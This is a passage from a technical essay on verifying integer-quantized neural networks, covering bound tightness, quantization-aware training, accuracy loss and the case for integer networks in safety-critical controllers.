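Both methods took less than a second on average. The new method gives tighter bounds for small regions, but when the region grows by a factor of about nine, its interval becomes about 500 times wider. That width must come mainly from approximating each neuron rather than from quantization, since at 0.074 the new method's bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although a 10-bit network should be much closer to the original. Letting both networks share the noise terms of their inputs also hardly changed the average, which suggests that the looseness builds up in the hidden layers.

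All 150 runs were centered on the same input, so other regions may behave differently. The reference network is the exact model, so relating the integer network to the float32 network in use also requires a deviation bound for float32, such as Murray's.

For fixed-point arithmetic in general, Szász and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Lohar and colleagues, in which the rounding error from quantization is bounded. As with float32, the bound has to be small compared with the lead, but 8-bit rounding error is a much larger fraction of the lead.

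### Training with rounding included

Quantization-aware training removes the need to prove that the integer network resembles the float original. It rounds weights and activations during training as the device will, so the weights adapt to the rounding. The float weights are used only for training, so no theorem about them is needed. Henzinger and colleagues trained their 6-bit network this way.

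Training adapts the weights to one format. *Symmetry Regularization and Saturating Nonlinearity for Robust Quantization* (2022) reports that accuracy drops significantly when such a network runs at a different bit width, and proposes changes to training that reduce the drop. If an operator moves a verified 8-bit network to 6 bits, the proof no longer applies and accuracy will probably drop too.

### What integer-only inference costs in accuracy

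For image models, the accuracy loss at 8 bits is usually small. Krishnamoorthi's 2018 figure of 2% is for networks with a separate scale per channel and no retraining. Giacobbe and colleagues' much simpler classifier scored 94.7% on the full MNIST test set in floating point. With rounding added only after training, it needed 7 bits to pass 90% and 10 bits to reach 94%. Their scheme gives every weight the same number of binary digits after the point, which wastes more precision than separate scales do.

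The accuracy lost to integer-only quantization is harder to judge for transformers. Karim's tests of tritify established that different machines produce the same bits, but a network can do that and still give worse answers than its float version. The accuracy of 8-bit language models that rescale in floating point does not show how accurate an integer-only version would be. For a particular network, the loss is easy to measure by running both versions on the same test set.

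### The argument for integer networks in safety-critical use

The argument starts from the premise that a proof protects people only if it describes the function that runs. Attacks on exact-arithmetic certificates strongly support this, but the premise alone doesn't favor integers, because Murray's certifier covers float32 execution with a modest penalty on most of his networks. A developer with a dense ReLU network and comfortable margins may have no reason to quantize.

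A second premise is that people can write a complete definition of the integer network and test devices against it. As the previous section showed, this is much easier for integers than for float32.

The proof must also be feasible, and this premise is the weakest for large networks. If the property concerns a few specific inputs, the kernel can run the network on them. If it covers a region, current tools for exact integer semantics can handle only small networks and small changes to the input. A small controller such as ACAS Xu, with five inputs, is a realistic target, but a camera network with millions of neurons is not yet one unless the intervals happen to be tight enough.

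The integer network also has to perform its task well enough. Someone choosing a network for a safety-critical task should compare it with the best verified alternative, since a more accurate float32 network without a valid proof offers less assurance than its test score suggests. Still, a robustness theorem doesn't make up for a collision-avoidance network making more mistakes.

Hardware support for quantized networks varies. Phones support them well, and Henzinger and colleagues note that Tesla designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 to run 8-bit networks. An integer-only network could also run on a graphics card, but routines like the two Chen compared do the rescaling in floating point, so the network's developers might have to write their own integer rescaling code and accept a slower program.

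Some operations have no obvious integer form. A classifier's final softmax can be removed. Batch normalization uses fixed numbers after training, so software can merge it into the weights before rounding them. Softmax inside attention and the square roots in other kinds of normalization have to stay, so the specification must include their integer replacements. The theorem should also use the device's rule for breaking ties, because 8-bit scores are often equal. Giacobbe and colleagues count an image as robust if no other class scores higher than the right one, but a device that picks the first of two tied classes could still choose the wrong one.

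Finally, the proof applies only if operators run the verified network. The float32 file usually still exists, and operators might use it instead if it is more accurate or easier to run on a new machine. Some software can also switch to floating point for an operation that has no integer version on the device. Either change can happen without an error message. Developers can detect the substitution by having the device compare its stored integer weights with those in the theorem and then run a few test inputs whose outputs the kernel has already proved. For the example neuron, the device would have to return exactly 79 at (97, 37), whereas a float32 version would return about 0.7928 and fail.
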